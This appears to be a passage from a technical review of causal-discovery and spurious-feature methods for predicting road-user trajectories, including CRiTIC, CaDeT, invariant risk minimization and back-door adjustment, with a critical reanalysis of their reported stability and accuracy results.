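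Teng, Li and Huang (2026) ran the most direct recent test in their work on *CARGO*, a system for training cars to merge cooperatively. They simulate three vehicles, A, B and C, that share a hidden preference for one of five actions, such as speeding up or changing lanes. At each step, every vehicle follows the preference with probability 0.6. B also copies A's last action with probability *ρ*, and C copies B's. Otherwise they act at random. The only true causal links are from A to B and from B to C.

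Their method estimates the hidden preference from the vehicles' past actions. With that estimate fixed, it compares the forecast for one vehicle given what another vehicle actually did with the average forecast over everything the other vehicle could have done. It repeats this comparison for 64 plausible values of the hidden preference and keeps a link only if the difference is large and consistent. The table shows how often the method selected the links.

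| Probability of copying (*ρ*) | True link A to B | True link B to C | False link A to C | False link C to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Nearly always | Nearly always | At most 0.01 | At most 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Without an estimate of the hidden preference, the method often selected all four false links. Modelling the common cause helps, but most of the benefit disappears when the true influence is weak. One likely reason is that the method compares each link's strength with the average across all links, so false links are easier to select when the true ones are weak.

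Real traffic would be harder. The hidden preference stays constant throughout each simulated trajectory, so past actions reveal it more and more clearly, whereas a traffic light can change just before a driver acts. The simulated vehicles also act at random at least 20% of the time, and these actions work as small experiments that real traffic rarely provides, since drivers seldom set off at random at a red light. Teng and colleagues state that their causal interpretation depends on the estimate capturing everything the two vehicles' actions have in common, and on the data containing enough different actions.

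Other work since 2025 addresses different problems. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) infers graphs from simulated driving scenarios with LiNGAM, which relies on the fact that an effect contains its cause's random variation but not the reverse. A time-series version of LiNGAM was one of the two methods that failed almost completely in Howard and Kunze's benchmark. The 2025 paper scores a graph by how well it fits the observed data, and a false arrow from R to Y would fit them very well. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) provides a causal graph for each scene that marks every visible object as active, dormant or a distractor for the self-driving car. It uses the graphs to test driving models that work from camera images and language, and does not infer the graphs from tracks.

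None of these studies reliably recovers causal links from recorded tracks alone when a common cause is missing from the data. The methods that work best in this case use outside knowledge, such as a model of how drivers avoid collisions or the assumption that the hidden cause stays constant.

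## Gating attention with a learned causal graph

CRiTIC, a predictor that Ahmadi and colleagues presented at ICRA 2025, is the most direct test of whether causal discovery can filter out spurious dependence. It infers a causal graph for each scene from about a second of motion, then blocks information from agents that the graph does not link to the target. Deleting non-causal agents affected CRiTIC less than half as much, relative to its original error, as it affected MTR, the Transformer-based predictor on which CRiTIC builds. However, CRiTIC's forecasts were less accurate than MTR's both before and after the deletion.

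### Scoring each pair of agents

CRiTIC first turns each agent's track and the map around it into a token that contains no information about other agents. The filter depends on this separation because, if B's token contained information about R, a target that used B would receive it too, even if the graph excluded R.

The causal discovery network then scores every ordered pair of agents by message passing. It combines the tokens of each pair into a message, adds up the messages each agent receives, and turns the results into scores. The score for a link from R to Y can therefore depend on other cars, such as one driving between them. One network infers a different graph for every scene and learns without labels of the correct links, as in the amortised causal discovery of Löwe and colleagues.

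The obvious way to use the scores would be to keep or drop each link outright. But training relies on small changes to the model's weights that lower the loss, and a small change in a score usually leaves a yes-or-no decision as it was. CRiTIC therefore gives each link a random strength between 0 and 1 during training:

$$A_{ij}=\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{s_{ij}+\ln u-\ln(1-u)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the score for the link that lets agent *i* use information about agent *j*, and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. The temperature *τ* controls how close the link strengths are to 0 or 1. A score of 2.2 corresponds to a 90% probability of a link. With that score and *τ* at 0.5, the strength is 0.99 if *u* is 0.5 and 0.18 if *u* is 0.05, and it exceeds one half in 90% of draws.

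After training, a threshold replaces the random draw. In an example from Ahmadi and colleagues, three of four agents have link strengths of 0.7 to 0.9 with one another, while no link to or from the fourth is stronger than 0.2. The final graph keeps the six links among the three agents and drops the other six. It has an edge share of 50%, which is the fraction of possible links between different agents that it keeps. Developers can lower the edge share by raising the threshold, without retraining the model.

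### Deciding which links to keep

An extra input rarely increases the training loss, so without a penalty the network would have little reason to exclude anyone. CRiTIC's sparsity loss measures how far a link's probability *q* is from a low target probability *p*:

$$\text{KL}=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

For example, if the target *p* is 0.1, a link with probability *q* = 0.1 has no penalty, and one with *q* = 0.9 has a penalty of 1.76. Training multiplies this penalty by a weight, so the network keeps a link only if it reduces the rest of the loss by more than the weighted penalty. Probabilities below the target also have a small penalty (0.07 for *q* = 0.01), so the penalty does not favor dropping every link.

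As in the model of Kipf and colleagues, the penalty removes the links that improve prediction least. It can therefore keep a link to a road user that helps prediction but has no causal influence, and remove the link to a car whose influence is real but weak.

CRiTIC also trains the graph on a reconstruction task. It blanks out the tokens of some agents, and a small network has to restore them in two steps:

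$$H_2=\text{ReLU}(\tilde A H_1W_1)\qquad\qquad H_3=\tilde A H_2W_2$$

*H*<sub>1</sub> contains the tokens, some of them blank, and *H*<sub>3</sub> contains the restored versions. *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> are learned matrices, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *Ã* is the graph, with the strengths in each row scaled to sum to one. Each step gives an agent a weighted average of information from the agents linked to it, so the network can restore a blank token only from agents one or two links away. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between the original and restored tokens, which is −1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

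The task gives the discovery network feedback on its links independently of the forecast. But the agent most useful for restoring Y's token may well be one that moves like Y. If R and Y are at the same traffic light, the task would reward a link between them even though neither influences the other.

### Replacing excluded agents with noise

The graph takes effect through a gate on the attention weights. Let *Φ* be the ordinary weights from the softmax, *A* the graph, and *V′* the agents' values after normalisation. The gated output is

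$$\text{CausalAttn}=(\Phi\odot A)\,V'+\alpha\,\big(\Phi\odot(1-A)\big)\,N$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. *N* is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and *α* scales it. An agent with a link strength of 1 passes on its value as usual, while one with a link strength of 0 passes on noise. Normalising the values stops the network from making them so large that the noise no longer matters.

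Suppose Y's attention weights are 0.5 for R, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for a cyclist, and the graph excludes R. Each value is again a single made-up number.

| Neighbour | Attention weight | Link strength | Value | Contribution without gate | Contribution with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Cyclist | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.3 | −0.2 |

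During training, R also contributes noise. With *α* at 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, more than twice the size of the remaining signal. The model can reduce the noise by lowering R's attention weight. If that weight falls to 0.1 and those of B and the cyclist rise proportionally, to 0.54 and 0.36, the noise's standard deviation falls to 0.1 and the signal grows to −0.36. Training with the gate therefore also changes the attention weights. After training, *α* is zero, so excluded agents add nothing.

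The gate adapts a method from *Ignorance is Bliss* (Tomar, Islam and colleagues, 2023), which trained control policies to let through as little of their input as possible while still doing the task. These policies were considerably more robust to irrelevant visual features. However, the training objective determines what is relevant, so a link that reliably lowers the forecasting loss counts as relevant even if it is spurious.

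As written, the formula doesn't fully isolate the target from an excluded agent. The softmax includes R before the gate removes its value, so R still reduces the weights of B and the cyclist. Deleting R from the scene raises those weights to 0.6 and 0.4 and changes the output from −0.2 to −0.4. This effect shrinks as the model learns to give R less weight. Deleting R can also change the scores of the remaining links, because the discovery network exchanges messages among all the agents.

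CRiTIC applies the gate in MTR's encoder, which has six Transformer layers. Ahmadi and colleagues changed this encoder so that it mixes only agent tokens, each of which already contains information about the nearby map. Across several layers, information can travel along a chain of links. A pedestrian who makes B brake can affect Y's token through B, without a direct link to Y. The gate can therefore account for indirect causal agents, so a low edge share for the target doesn't mean that information from only a few agents reaches it.

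### Stability at the cost of accuracy

To test CRiTIC, Ahmadi and colleagues deleted every agent that Roelofs and colleagues' human labellers had not marked as causal. They trained some models to forecast only the recording car. They trained others to forecast the dataset's usual targets as well, using a fifth of the training data. They scored all the models on their forecasts for the recording car.

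| Model | Targets in training | Edge share | minADE before (m) | minADE after (m) | Deletion sensitivity (m) | Share of minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | Recording car | No graph | 0.339 | 0.360 | 0.073 | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC | Recording car | 20% | 0.362 | 0.380 | 0.058 | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC | Recording car | 4% | 0.389 | 0.399 | 0.039 | 9.9% |
| MTR | Several | No graph | 0.384 | 0.407 | 0.075 | 19.5% |
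| CRiTIC | Several | 20% | 0.395 | 0.413 | 0.061 | 15.4% |
| CRiTIC | Several | 4% | 0.426 | 0.441 | 0.040 | 9.4% |

The headline improvement of 54% is the fall in sensitivity from 21.5% to 9.9% of the original error. In metres, sensitivity fell by 47%. The rest of the improvement comes from dividing by a larger original error, which makes a less accurate model look more stable.

For the models trained on the recording car, CRiTIC's error in the unaltered scenes is 7% higher than MTR's at an edge share of 20% and 15% higher at 4%. MTR also remains more accurate after the supposedly misleading agents are deleted. Its error in these altered scenes is 0.360 metres, slightly lower than CRiTIC's best result in the unaltered ones, 0.362. With several targets, CRiTIC's error at an edge share of 20% is 3% higher than MTR's.

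Stability may still have some value for a planner. Sensors stop detecting distant cars and then detect them again, and forecasts that jump each time could make a car brake for no reason. The deletion test measures this poorly because it removes 87% of the agents at once and compares average errors.

SceneTransformer's results further weaken the case for CRiTIC's trade-off. The version that Roelofs and colleagues trained on the recording car had a sensitivity of 0.067 metres, only slightly above CRiTIC's 0.058 at an edge share of 20%. Its error was 0.250, much lower than CRiTIC's. The two groups trained their models separately, so this comparison is less reliable than the one with MTR.

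### Why ignoring everyone looks perfect

A model that ignores all surrounding agents would be perfectly stable, so Ahmadi and colleagues argue that researchers should always report stability together with the edge share, and that developers should choose the edge share through a safety analysis.

Ahmadi and colleagues count the edge share from the recording car's point of view. In a scene with 31 other agents, an edge share of 20% keeps about six agents, and a share of 4% keeps just over one. The human labellers marked 13% of agents as causal, or about four in such a scene. At an edge share of 4%, even a graph with only correct links would miss about two thirds of the labelled causal agents. The labels are generous, so some of those agents may not have mattered, but the setting with the best stability probably also excludes many that did.

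A fall in sensitivity is weak evidence on its own that a model can identify which agents are causal. Suppose a system used MTR but ignored all surrounding agents in a random 47% of scenes. Its sensitivity would fall by 47%, from 0.073 to 0.039 metres, matching CRiTIC at an edge share of 4% without using any information about which agents are causal.

The loss in accuracy depends on how much worse a predictor does without neighbours. In Ettinger and colleagues' experiment with a simple network and a map, leaving out interactions raised the error by 13%. Jost and colleagues found a 28% increase for MTR, although that model was not trained to work without neighbours. If the same percentages applied here, the random system's error would be 0.360 or 0.383 metres, compared with 0.389 for CRiTIC. The comparison is rough because the percentages come from different targets and models, but it suggests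 that CRiTIC at 4% may have lost about as much accuracy as a system that did not choose between agents.

At an edge share of 20% with several targets, CRiTIC compares better with the random system. Its sensitivity is 19% lower than MTR's, and its error is 3% higher. The random system's error would rise by between 2% and 5% for the same reduction in sensitivity.

### What each part contributes

Comparing CRiTIC with MTR also mixes the effect of the graph with that of the changed encoder. A fairer comparison removes parts of CRiTIC and leaves the rest unchanged, as Ahmadi and colleagues did for the version with several targets.

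| Version | minADE (m) | Deletion sensitivity, share of minADE | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No causal graph | 0.385 | 23.6% | – |
| Graph, no reconstruction task | 0.391 | 15.7% | 0.348 |
| Graph and reconstruction task | 0.395 | 15.4% | 0.373 |

Adding the graph reduced sensitivity by about a third and raised the error by less than 3%. This is the best evidence that the graph and its gate improve stability, because the rest of the architecture stays the same. The version without a graph was less stable than the original MTR, which had a sensitivity of 19.5%. So the changed encoder seems to have made the model less stable, and part of the gain from the graph makes up for that.

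The reconstruction task hardly affected stability. The published results give only one figure per version, but Jost and colleagues found that the sensitivity of MTR models trained with different seeds had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. The fall from 15.7% to 15.4% is well within that variation, but the fall from 23.6% to 15.7% is much too large for different seeds to explain.

Mean average precision, the benchmark score that takes confidence into account, fell from 0.824 to 0.818 with the full method. Ahmadi and colleagues consider the drop justified and attribute the slightly better score of the model without a graph to overfitting to spurious features. But overfitting normally makes a model worse on scenes it has not seen, and these scores come from validation scenes. A link that improves forecasts there is useful evidence under ordinary conditions, although it may fail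 when conditions change.

### Agreement with human labels

The last column of the table compares the link scores with the human labels. Precision is the share of linked agents that people labelled causal, and recall is the share of agents labelled causal that the graph links. If a graph links six agents and three of them are among the four labelled causal, its precision is 50% and its recall is 75%. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. The area under the precision-recall curve combines all thresholds into one number, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

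Random scores would give an area of about 0.13, because 13% of agents are causal. CRiTIC's 0.373 is almost three times as high, so the discovery network has learned something related to human judgement without labels. The network is still far from reliable. For comparison, one that found every causal agent but also selected one non-causal agent for each causal one would have 50% precision at full recall.

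Distance could explain part of the agreement. Causal agents tend to be closer to the recording car, so ranking agents by distance should also beat chance. A discovery network could therefore score fairly well by mainly favouring nearby agents. Scoring a distance ranking against the same labels, and using it in the gate with the same share of edges, would test this.

The limits of the labels also affect this score. For example, the labellers did not have to trace chains of influence, so the network could score lower for correctly linking an indirect causal agent.

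In the ablation, the reconstruction task raised the area from 0.348 to 0.373 but left stability almost unchanged. If CRiTIC were stable because it had identified the right agents, better identification should have made it more stable. The improvement in agreement is small, though, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

### Results on the standard benchmark

On Waymo's standard test, where models forecast many targets in unaltered scenes, CRiTIC and MTR performed almost equally well.

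| Model | Mean average precision | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.413 | 0.605 | 1.221 | 13.5% |
| CRiTIC | 0.417 | 0.603 | 1.228 | 13.4% |

CRiTIC was slightly better on three of the four measures, and on all four in the validation scenes. Several other entries did better than CRiTIC, including a version of MTR that combines several models and has a minADE of 0.564 metres.

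These results show that a gated model can match the benchmark accuracy of an ungated one, but not that it can do so at the headline level of stability. The benchmark table gives no edge share, and the stability tests used models trained for other targets or on less data. In those tests, greater stability always came with higher error. To claim both benefits together, researchers would need to measure deletion sensitivity and benchmark accuracy on the same trained model with the same threshold.

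### The cross-domain result

Ahmadi and colleagues also report that CRiTIC improves performance in unfamiliar places by up to 29%. They tested this on the INTERACTION dataset, using a split from *CILF* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2023), which presents a training method for unfamiliar traffic. The training data come from the three largest subsets, which contain about three quarters of the data: an American roundabout, an American intersection and a Chinese motorway merge. The other eight subsets, used for testing, show different places, but these are also roundabouts, intersections and a merge.

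| Model | Average error, training places (m) | Average error, new places (m) | Gap (m) | Final error, training places (m) | Final error, new places (m) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 1.07 | 0.73 |
| CRiTIC | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.07 | 0.56 |

The 29% refers to the gap in average error between new places and the training places, which shrank from 0.28 to 0.20 metres. Of this reduction, 0.03 metres came from better forecasts in new places and 0.05 metres from worse forecasts in the training places. The average error in new places fell by only 7%. The final error there did not change, so the gap in final error shrank from 0.73 to 0.56 metres only because the final error in the training places rose by 50%.

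The gap between a model's errors in familiar and new places is a misleading measure of how well it predicts in new places. A model with an error of 0.42 metres everywhere would have a gap of zero, but it would be no better than MTR in new places and three times worse in familiar ones.

The older models in the same comparison have errors of more than 2 metres in new places, but they also forecast further ahead, which naturally increases the error. Li and colleagues gave them three seconds of history and had them forecast the next five, whereas CRiTIC and MTR receive one second and forecast three, so only the comparison with MTR is informative.

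Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that non-causal agents cause part of the difference between places, and that CRiTIC is less affected because it depends on them less. This is possible, but the numbers have a simpler explanation. Limiting overfitting tends to raise the error on training data and may lower it on new data. Noise in the attention layers and a penalty on links could have this effect even if the graph selected agents badly.

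### Causes, or just less information

If CRiTIC were stable because its graph excluded the right agents, that would be evidence of successful causal discovery. The main evidence against this explanation comes from Ahmadi and colleagues' own experiments. CRiTIC was still more stable than MTR and the other models they compared it with when they set the edge share to 100%, so that the gate excluded no agents.

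They attribute this to the information bottleneck during training, which they think brings the model's attention weights into line with the graph. The worked example of the gate shows how this could happen, since the model learns to give R less weight because of the noise from R. The finding is therefore equally compatible with a correct graph and with a model that learned to depend less on all its neighbours because noise might replace any of them.

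Two experiments could help distinguish between these explanations. One would train the same model with links chosen at random, or by distance, at the same edge share and noise level. If its stability were similar, the choice of agents would not matter much. The other would delete the causal agents. A predictor that had learned which agents are causal should become less sensitive to non-causal agents but still react strongly to causal ones. The published stability results for CRiTIC cover only the deletion of non-causal agents, and a model that ignored all other agents would also do well on them.

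A general loss of sensitivity is a reasonable expectation because the conditional information bottleneck of Jost and colleagues, which has no graph, reduced MTR's reaction to causal and non-causal agents by similar proportions. It did not make the model better at identifying the causal ones. CRiTIC reduced sensitivity to non-causal agents more than the bottleneck did, so its graph may do something that plain compression does not. But CRiTIC's error also rose, whereas the bottleneck made MTR slightly more accurate.

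Like other methods trained on prediction error, CRiTIC has no way to reject a link that comes from a hidden common cause, such as a traffic light that the model can't detect reliably. Ahmadi and colleagues list addressing hidden common causes as a next step, along with causal links between agents and parts of the map such as traffic lights.

A link to the light could help where its state is known, because R would then add little and the penalty could remove R. But most signal states in Waymo's data are missing or unknown, and for those scenes the model would still need to estimate the hidden state.

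### Later work

No independent retest of CRiTIC seems to have appeared. Jost and colleagues describe the method but did not run it, and none of the ten publications listed on the lead researcher's project page, *CRiTIC* (Ahmadi, 2026), is a follow-up. An independent test would be useful because even the baseline sensitivity of MTR is uncertain. Jost and colleagues measured a deletion sensitivity of 12.7% for MTR, while Ahmadi and colleagues report 19.5% and 21.5%. The lower figure would make an ordinary MTR more stable than CRiTIC at an edge share of 20%. Differences in training data and targets may explain the discrepancy, but they also mean that percentages from different papers can't be ranked against one another.

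Teng and colleagues have since used a learned graph in a related task, cooperative merging, where a graph of who influences whom helps to divide credit among the cars during training. Replacing it with a graph that linked every vehicle to every other lowered the success rate in medium traffic from 50.67% to 23.00% and raised the crash rate from 2.67% to 16.00%. The trained cars drive without the graph, so it isn't a filter on the finished system. Its effect lasted beyond training, as in CRiTIC, which remained stable with the gate removed. The comparison also has the same limitation as CRiTIC's, because a sparse graph chosen by distance might have helped as well.

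Qiu and Fuse (2026) report the closest parallel to CRiTIC, a test with pedestrians, in *Causal Discovery and Deep Learning-based Interaction-aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*. They also restrict attention to the links in a causal graph, but they infer the graph separately for each scene with LiNGAM instead of training it to improve forecasts. The forecasting loss therefore can't directly add a link to a bystander whose motion happens to help prediction. However, LiNGAM assumes that the data include all common causes.

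The method needs more time steps than variables, and each pedestrian adds two variables, one for each coordinate. Qiu and Fuse therefore used 23 steps of history (9.2 seconds), which allows at most 11 pedestrians, instead of the usual eight steps, which would allow only three. They compared the causal graph with one that links all pedestrians and with rules that link only pedestrians within a certain distance of each other. The table gives minADE in metres for the best of 20 forecasts.

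| Recordings | Causal graph | Everyone linked | Linked within 5 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.375 | 0.488 | 0.382 |
| HOTEL | 0.151 | 0.161 | 0.138 |
| UNIV | 0.540 | 0.520 | 0.638 |
| ZARA1 | 0.613 | 0.455 | 0.448 |
| ZARA2 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.252 |
| Average | 0.389 | 0.376 | 0.371 |

The 5-metre rule had the lowest average error, and the causal graph did slightly worse than linking everyone. Qiu and Fuse nevertheless conclude that causal links are better than a fixed distance, partly because the right distance is hard to choose. Rules of 1 and 2 metres had higher average errors, at 0.465 and 0.439. Without the ZARA1 data, the causal graph would have the lowest average error, at 0.33, compared with 0.35 for the 5-metre rule and 0.36 for linking everyone. Many pedestrians in ZARA1 stand still, and their tracks contain few clues about who influences whom.

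A causal graph can help when people move enough to reveal how they affect one another, but a simple distance rule is a strong alternative. The inferred links were also unstable. LiNGAM produced different graphs for two very similar scenes, and the model's attention to the other pedestrians changed with them. In another scene, the graph dropped a link that Qiu and Fuse thought was probably real, and the model forecast the wrong direction. A predictor in a car would have to infer its graph from about a ninth as much history.

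## Removing spurious features without naming agents

CRiTIC tries to remove spurious dependence by excluding whole road users. Other methods keep every road user in the scene and filter the model's internal features, the numbers that make up its tokens. They try to keep the features that determine the target's path and suppress the rest. A single feature can mix car R's speed, the bend ahead and car Y's own braking, so these methods do not establish whether R influences Y.

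### Keeping what is stable across places

Invariance methods assume that causal links hold everywhere, while spurious ones change from place to place. Developers sort the training data into environments, such as recordings from different cities. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) then looks for features on which the same final layer *w* gives the best forecasts in every environment. This is hard to solve exactly, so practical versions add a penalty to the loss:

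$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\Big(R_e+\lambda\lVert\nabla_w R_e\rVert^2\Big)$$

*R<sub>e</sub>* is the average loss in environment *e*, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇*<sub>w</sub>R<sub>e</sub>* is zero when no small change to the final layer would lower that loss.

Suppose a model forecasts Y as *a* times R, with "goes" coded as 1 and "stops" as −1. If the correlation between R and Y is *ρ* and each car goes half the time, the average squared error is 1 − 2*aρ* + *a*², which is lowest at *a* = *ρ*. In the earlier traffic light example, *ρ* is 0.81 when both cars obey the same light. In a second town, where the two lights show opposite colours in 30% of scenes, *ρ* is 0.32. No single non-zero *a* is best in both towns, so a strong penalty pushes *a* towards zero and R out of the forecast.

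*Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* (Liu, Cadei and colleagues, 2021) tested the penalty on the ETH-UCY pedestrian recordings with an artificial input added. The input stands for measurement noise, but its value rises with how much the pedestrian's velocity will change over the next eight steps, so it reveals part of what the model must predict. The four training places had input strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. At a strength of 64, an ordinary model's error rose to about 3.0, roughly three times its error within the training range, while the error of models trained with the penalty rose much less. On the original recordings, the penalty lowered the error in a held-out place from 0.536 to 0.457.

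The penalty can also suppress useful features, because a feature that varies between places isn't necessarily spurious. For example, the distance pedestrians prefer to keep from each other can vary, but it does affect how they walk. In another test, Liu and colleagues simulated pedestrians who kept at least 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 metres apart, then tested the models on pedestrians who kept 0.6 metres apart. The error was 0.192 without the penalty and 0.191 with it. Adding a second encoder that estimates the local style from example scenes reduced the error to 0.112 without the penalty and 0.107 with it.

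Li and colleagues used the penalty for vehicles in CILF, but only on features of the target's own past motion. A second encoder processes neighbours and the map, and learns what differs between places. A mask then keeps the features that contribute most to an accurate forecast, so if R's motion helped to predict Y, the mask would tend to keep it.

CILF lowered the average error of three older predictors by 3.7 to 5.5% in places held out from training. On NGSIM, a separate set of American recordings, the reduction was 1.1 to 4.4%. Errors fell by about as much in the training places as in the held-out ones, so the improvement may come from the extra encoders rather than better transfer.

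### When every environment has the same correlation

Invariance methods can detect a spurious link only if its strength varies. If R and Y share a light at every junction in both towns, *ρ* is 0.81 in both. The value *a* = 0.81 is then best in both towns, so the penalty is zero however large *λ* is, and R stays in the forecast.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this argument. It uses a number *γ* to measure how differently the environments shift the spurious features. If *γ* is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the invariant features. In one of the paper's models, the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/*γ*², so halving *γ* quadruples the amount. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

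The number of environments matters too. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove that the method finds the right predictor in a linear model if there are more environments than features whose link to the outcome varies. Otherwise, its solution relies on some of those features. Liu and colleagues trained on four places, and Li and colleagues trained on three in their cross-scenario test. Real traffic probably has far more such features than that.

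For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can nearly satisfy the penalty and appear correct on the training data, yet behave like an ordinary model in places that differ enough from that data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives cases where the method fails to find the invariant predictor even with infinitely many environments.

Results also depend on how developers group the recordings. Grouping them by city could hide the problem with R if each city has a similar mix of shared and separate lights, whereas grouping them by type of junction would expose it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, creates this kind of variation by building training sets that differ in the strength of the spurious link. To do the same for R and Y, developers would need to know which light governs which lane, and they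 could then give the predictor that information directly.

### Splitting features with inverted attention

Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli (2024), in *CaDeT*, create the variation inside the network, so they don't need to sort the data into environments. Their predictor splits the information about a target's surroundings into a "causal" half and a "spurious" half, using two sets of attention weights:

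$$\alpha_C=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)\qquad\qquad \alpha_S=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{-qk^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The first set is ordinary attention, and the second reverses the sign of every score. Here are both sets for the three neighbours in the earlier attention example:

| Neighbour | Score | Causal weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
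| B | 1 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| P (parked) | 0 | 0.090 | 0.665 |

As before, R has the largest weight only because it moves like Y, so any separation of causes has to come from training.

During training, the method alters the spurious half. It measures how much the mean and spread of these features vary within a batch of training examples, then draws new values from that range. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues use 1,000 such alterations. The full loss is

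$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}}+\lambda\,\text{Var}(\mathcal{L}_{\text{altered}})$$

The first term is the prediction loss when the model receives only the causal half. The second is the variance of the loss when the model also receives different versions of the spurious half. The variance is 0.027 if three versions give losses of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and zero if all three give 1.0. The model therefore learns to keep its accuracy the same whichever version it receives, and after training it forecasts from the causal half alone.

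This does little about R, because most of the information about R is in the half that training never alters. The network also adds the two halves together between its six layers, so the final causal half can contain information that an earlier layer treated as spurious.

CaDeT is nevertheless accurate. On the Argoverse 2 benchmark, it had a minADE of 0.67 metres and a minFDE of 1.24 metres, compared with 0.65 and 1.29 for QCNet, the strongest single model tested. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also trained models on three cities and tested them on others. In that test, CaDeT's minADE was 0.638 metres, compared with 0.897 for Forecast-MAE, another predictor.

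They also ran the deletion test from CausalAgents, removing all non-causal agents from Waymo's scenes.

| Model | Targets in training | minADE before (m) | minADE after (m) | Deletion sensitivity (m) | Share of minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | Several | 0.384 | 0.407 | 0.075 | 19.5% |
| CaDeT | Several | 0.312 | 0.327 | 0.026 | 8.3% |
| SceneTransformer | Recording car | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
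| CaDeT | Recording car | 0.253 | 0.254 | 0.026 | 10.3% |

This looks like a better result than CRiTIC's, because CaDeT is more stable than MTR and no less accurate, but the comparison may not be fair. MTR's figures for several targets are identical to those of Ahmadi and colleagues, who trained MTR on a fifth of the data. If the figures come from the same trained model, CaDeT had more training data, which Roelofs and colleagues found lowers both error and sensitivity. Data may not explain the whole difference, since CaDeT's sensitivity was still only 10.7% of its error when the model was trained on half its data.

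Another table in the paper is a reason for caution because its figures conflict. When the researchers altered the input tracks to mislead the model, CaDeT's average error rose by 0.140 metres, from 0.701 to 0.841, but the table gives the average absolute change per scene as 0.087 metres. An average of absolute changes can't be smaller than the change in the average, so at least one of these figures is wrong or doesn't follow the stated formula. The deletion results don't contain this contradiction.

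### Back-door adjustment with two road contexts

The third approach tries to remove the effect of a common cause *c* with a formula from Pearl's theory of causality:

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_c P(Y\mid X,c)\,P(c)$$

An ordinary forecast weights each context *c* by *P*(*c* | *X*), so the weights change with the observed *X*, whereas the adjusted forecast always uses *P*(*c*), which is how common the context is overall.

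Suppose there are two contexts, a jam ahead and an open road. *X* is whether R brakes and *Y* is whether car Y brakes. Within each context, the two cars act independently.

| Context | Share of the time | R brakes | Y brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jam | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Open road | 80% | 10% | 10% |

Seeing R brake raises the probability of a jam from 20% to 69%, so the ordinary forecast that Y brakes is 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 0.58. If R doesn't brake, the forecast is 0.12. The adjusted forecast keeps the jam probability at 20% whether or not R brakes, so it is always 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, which correctly reflects that R has no influence on Y.

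However, a predictor that can't detect the jam does worse with the adjusted forecast, with an average loss (negative log-likelihood) of 0.55, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary forecast. If the predictor can detect the jam, the best forecast is 0.80 in a jam and 0.10 on an open road, and averaging over the contexts loses that information. The adjusted forecast becomes the right one if R starts braking for reasons unrelated to the jam.

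### Learned substitutes for the context

The formula requires a list of contexts and their probabilities. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) uses traffic density, a named variable that affects both the time to a possible collision and the driver's manoeuvre. The three methods below use learned or generated vectors instead of a named variable.

Ge, Song and Huang (2023), in *Causal Intervention for Human Trajectory Prediction with Cross Attention Mechanism*, propose SEAD for pedestrians. They treat the social environment, such as how crowded a place is, as a common cause of a person's past and future motion. SEAD represents it with *n* = 32 learned vectors, each with a probability of 1/32, and adds the following term to the pedestrian's features:

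$$z=W\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{softmax}\left(\frac{q^{\top}k_i}{\sqrt d}\right)v_i\,\frac{1}{n}$$

The query *q* comes from the pedestrian's features, while the keys *k<sub>i</sub>* and values *v<sub>i</sub>* come from the learned vectors. The softmax weights therefore depend on the observed motion, and back-door adjustment is meant to avoid this dependence. The factor 1/*n* is the same for every vector, so the learned matrix *W* can absorb it. In the jam example, weights that depend on R's braking could move the forecast from 0.24 back towards 0.59.

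SEAD lowered the average error of four predictors on ETH-UCY by 0.03 to 0.05 metres. For STGAT, the error fell from 0.47 in Ge and colleagues' own reproduction to 0.42, but STGAT's published error is 0.43. SEAD's error at the final step is 0.90, which is worse than the 0.83 published for STGAT.

In *Beyond Patterns*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025) treat the road map as the common cause for vehicles. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, produces *n* variants of the map features, each with a probability of 1/*n*. The method also makes a second forecast with the target's past motion replaced by zeros, then subtracts it from the first to remove bias that comes from the surrounding agents. But the second forecast can also contain real influence, such as that of a pedestrian who makes the car stop.

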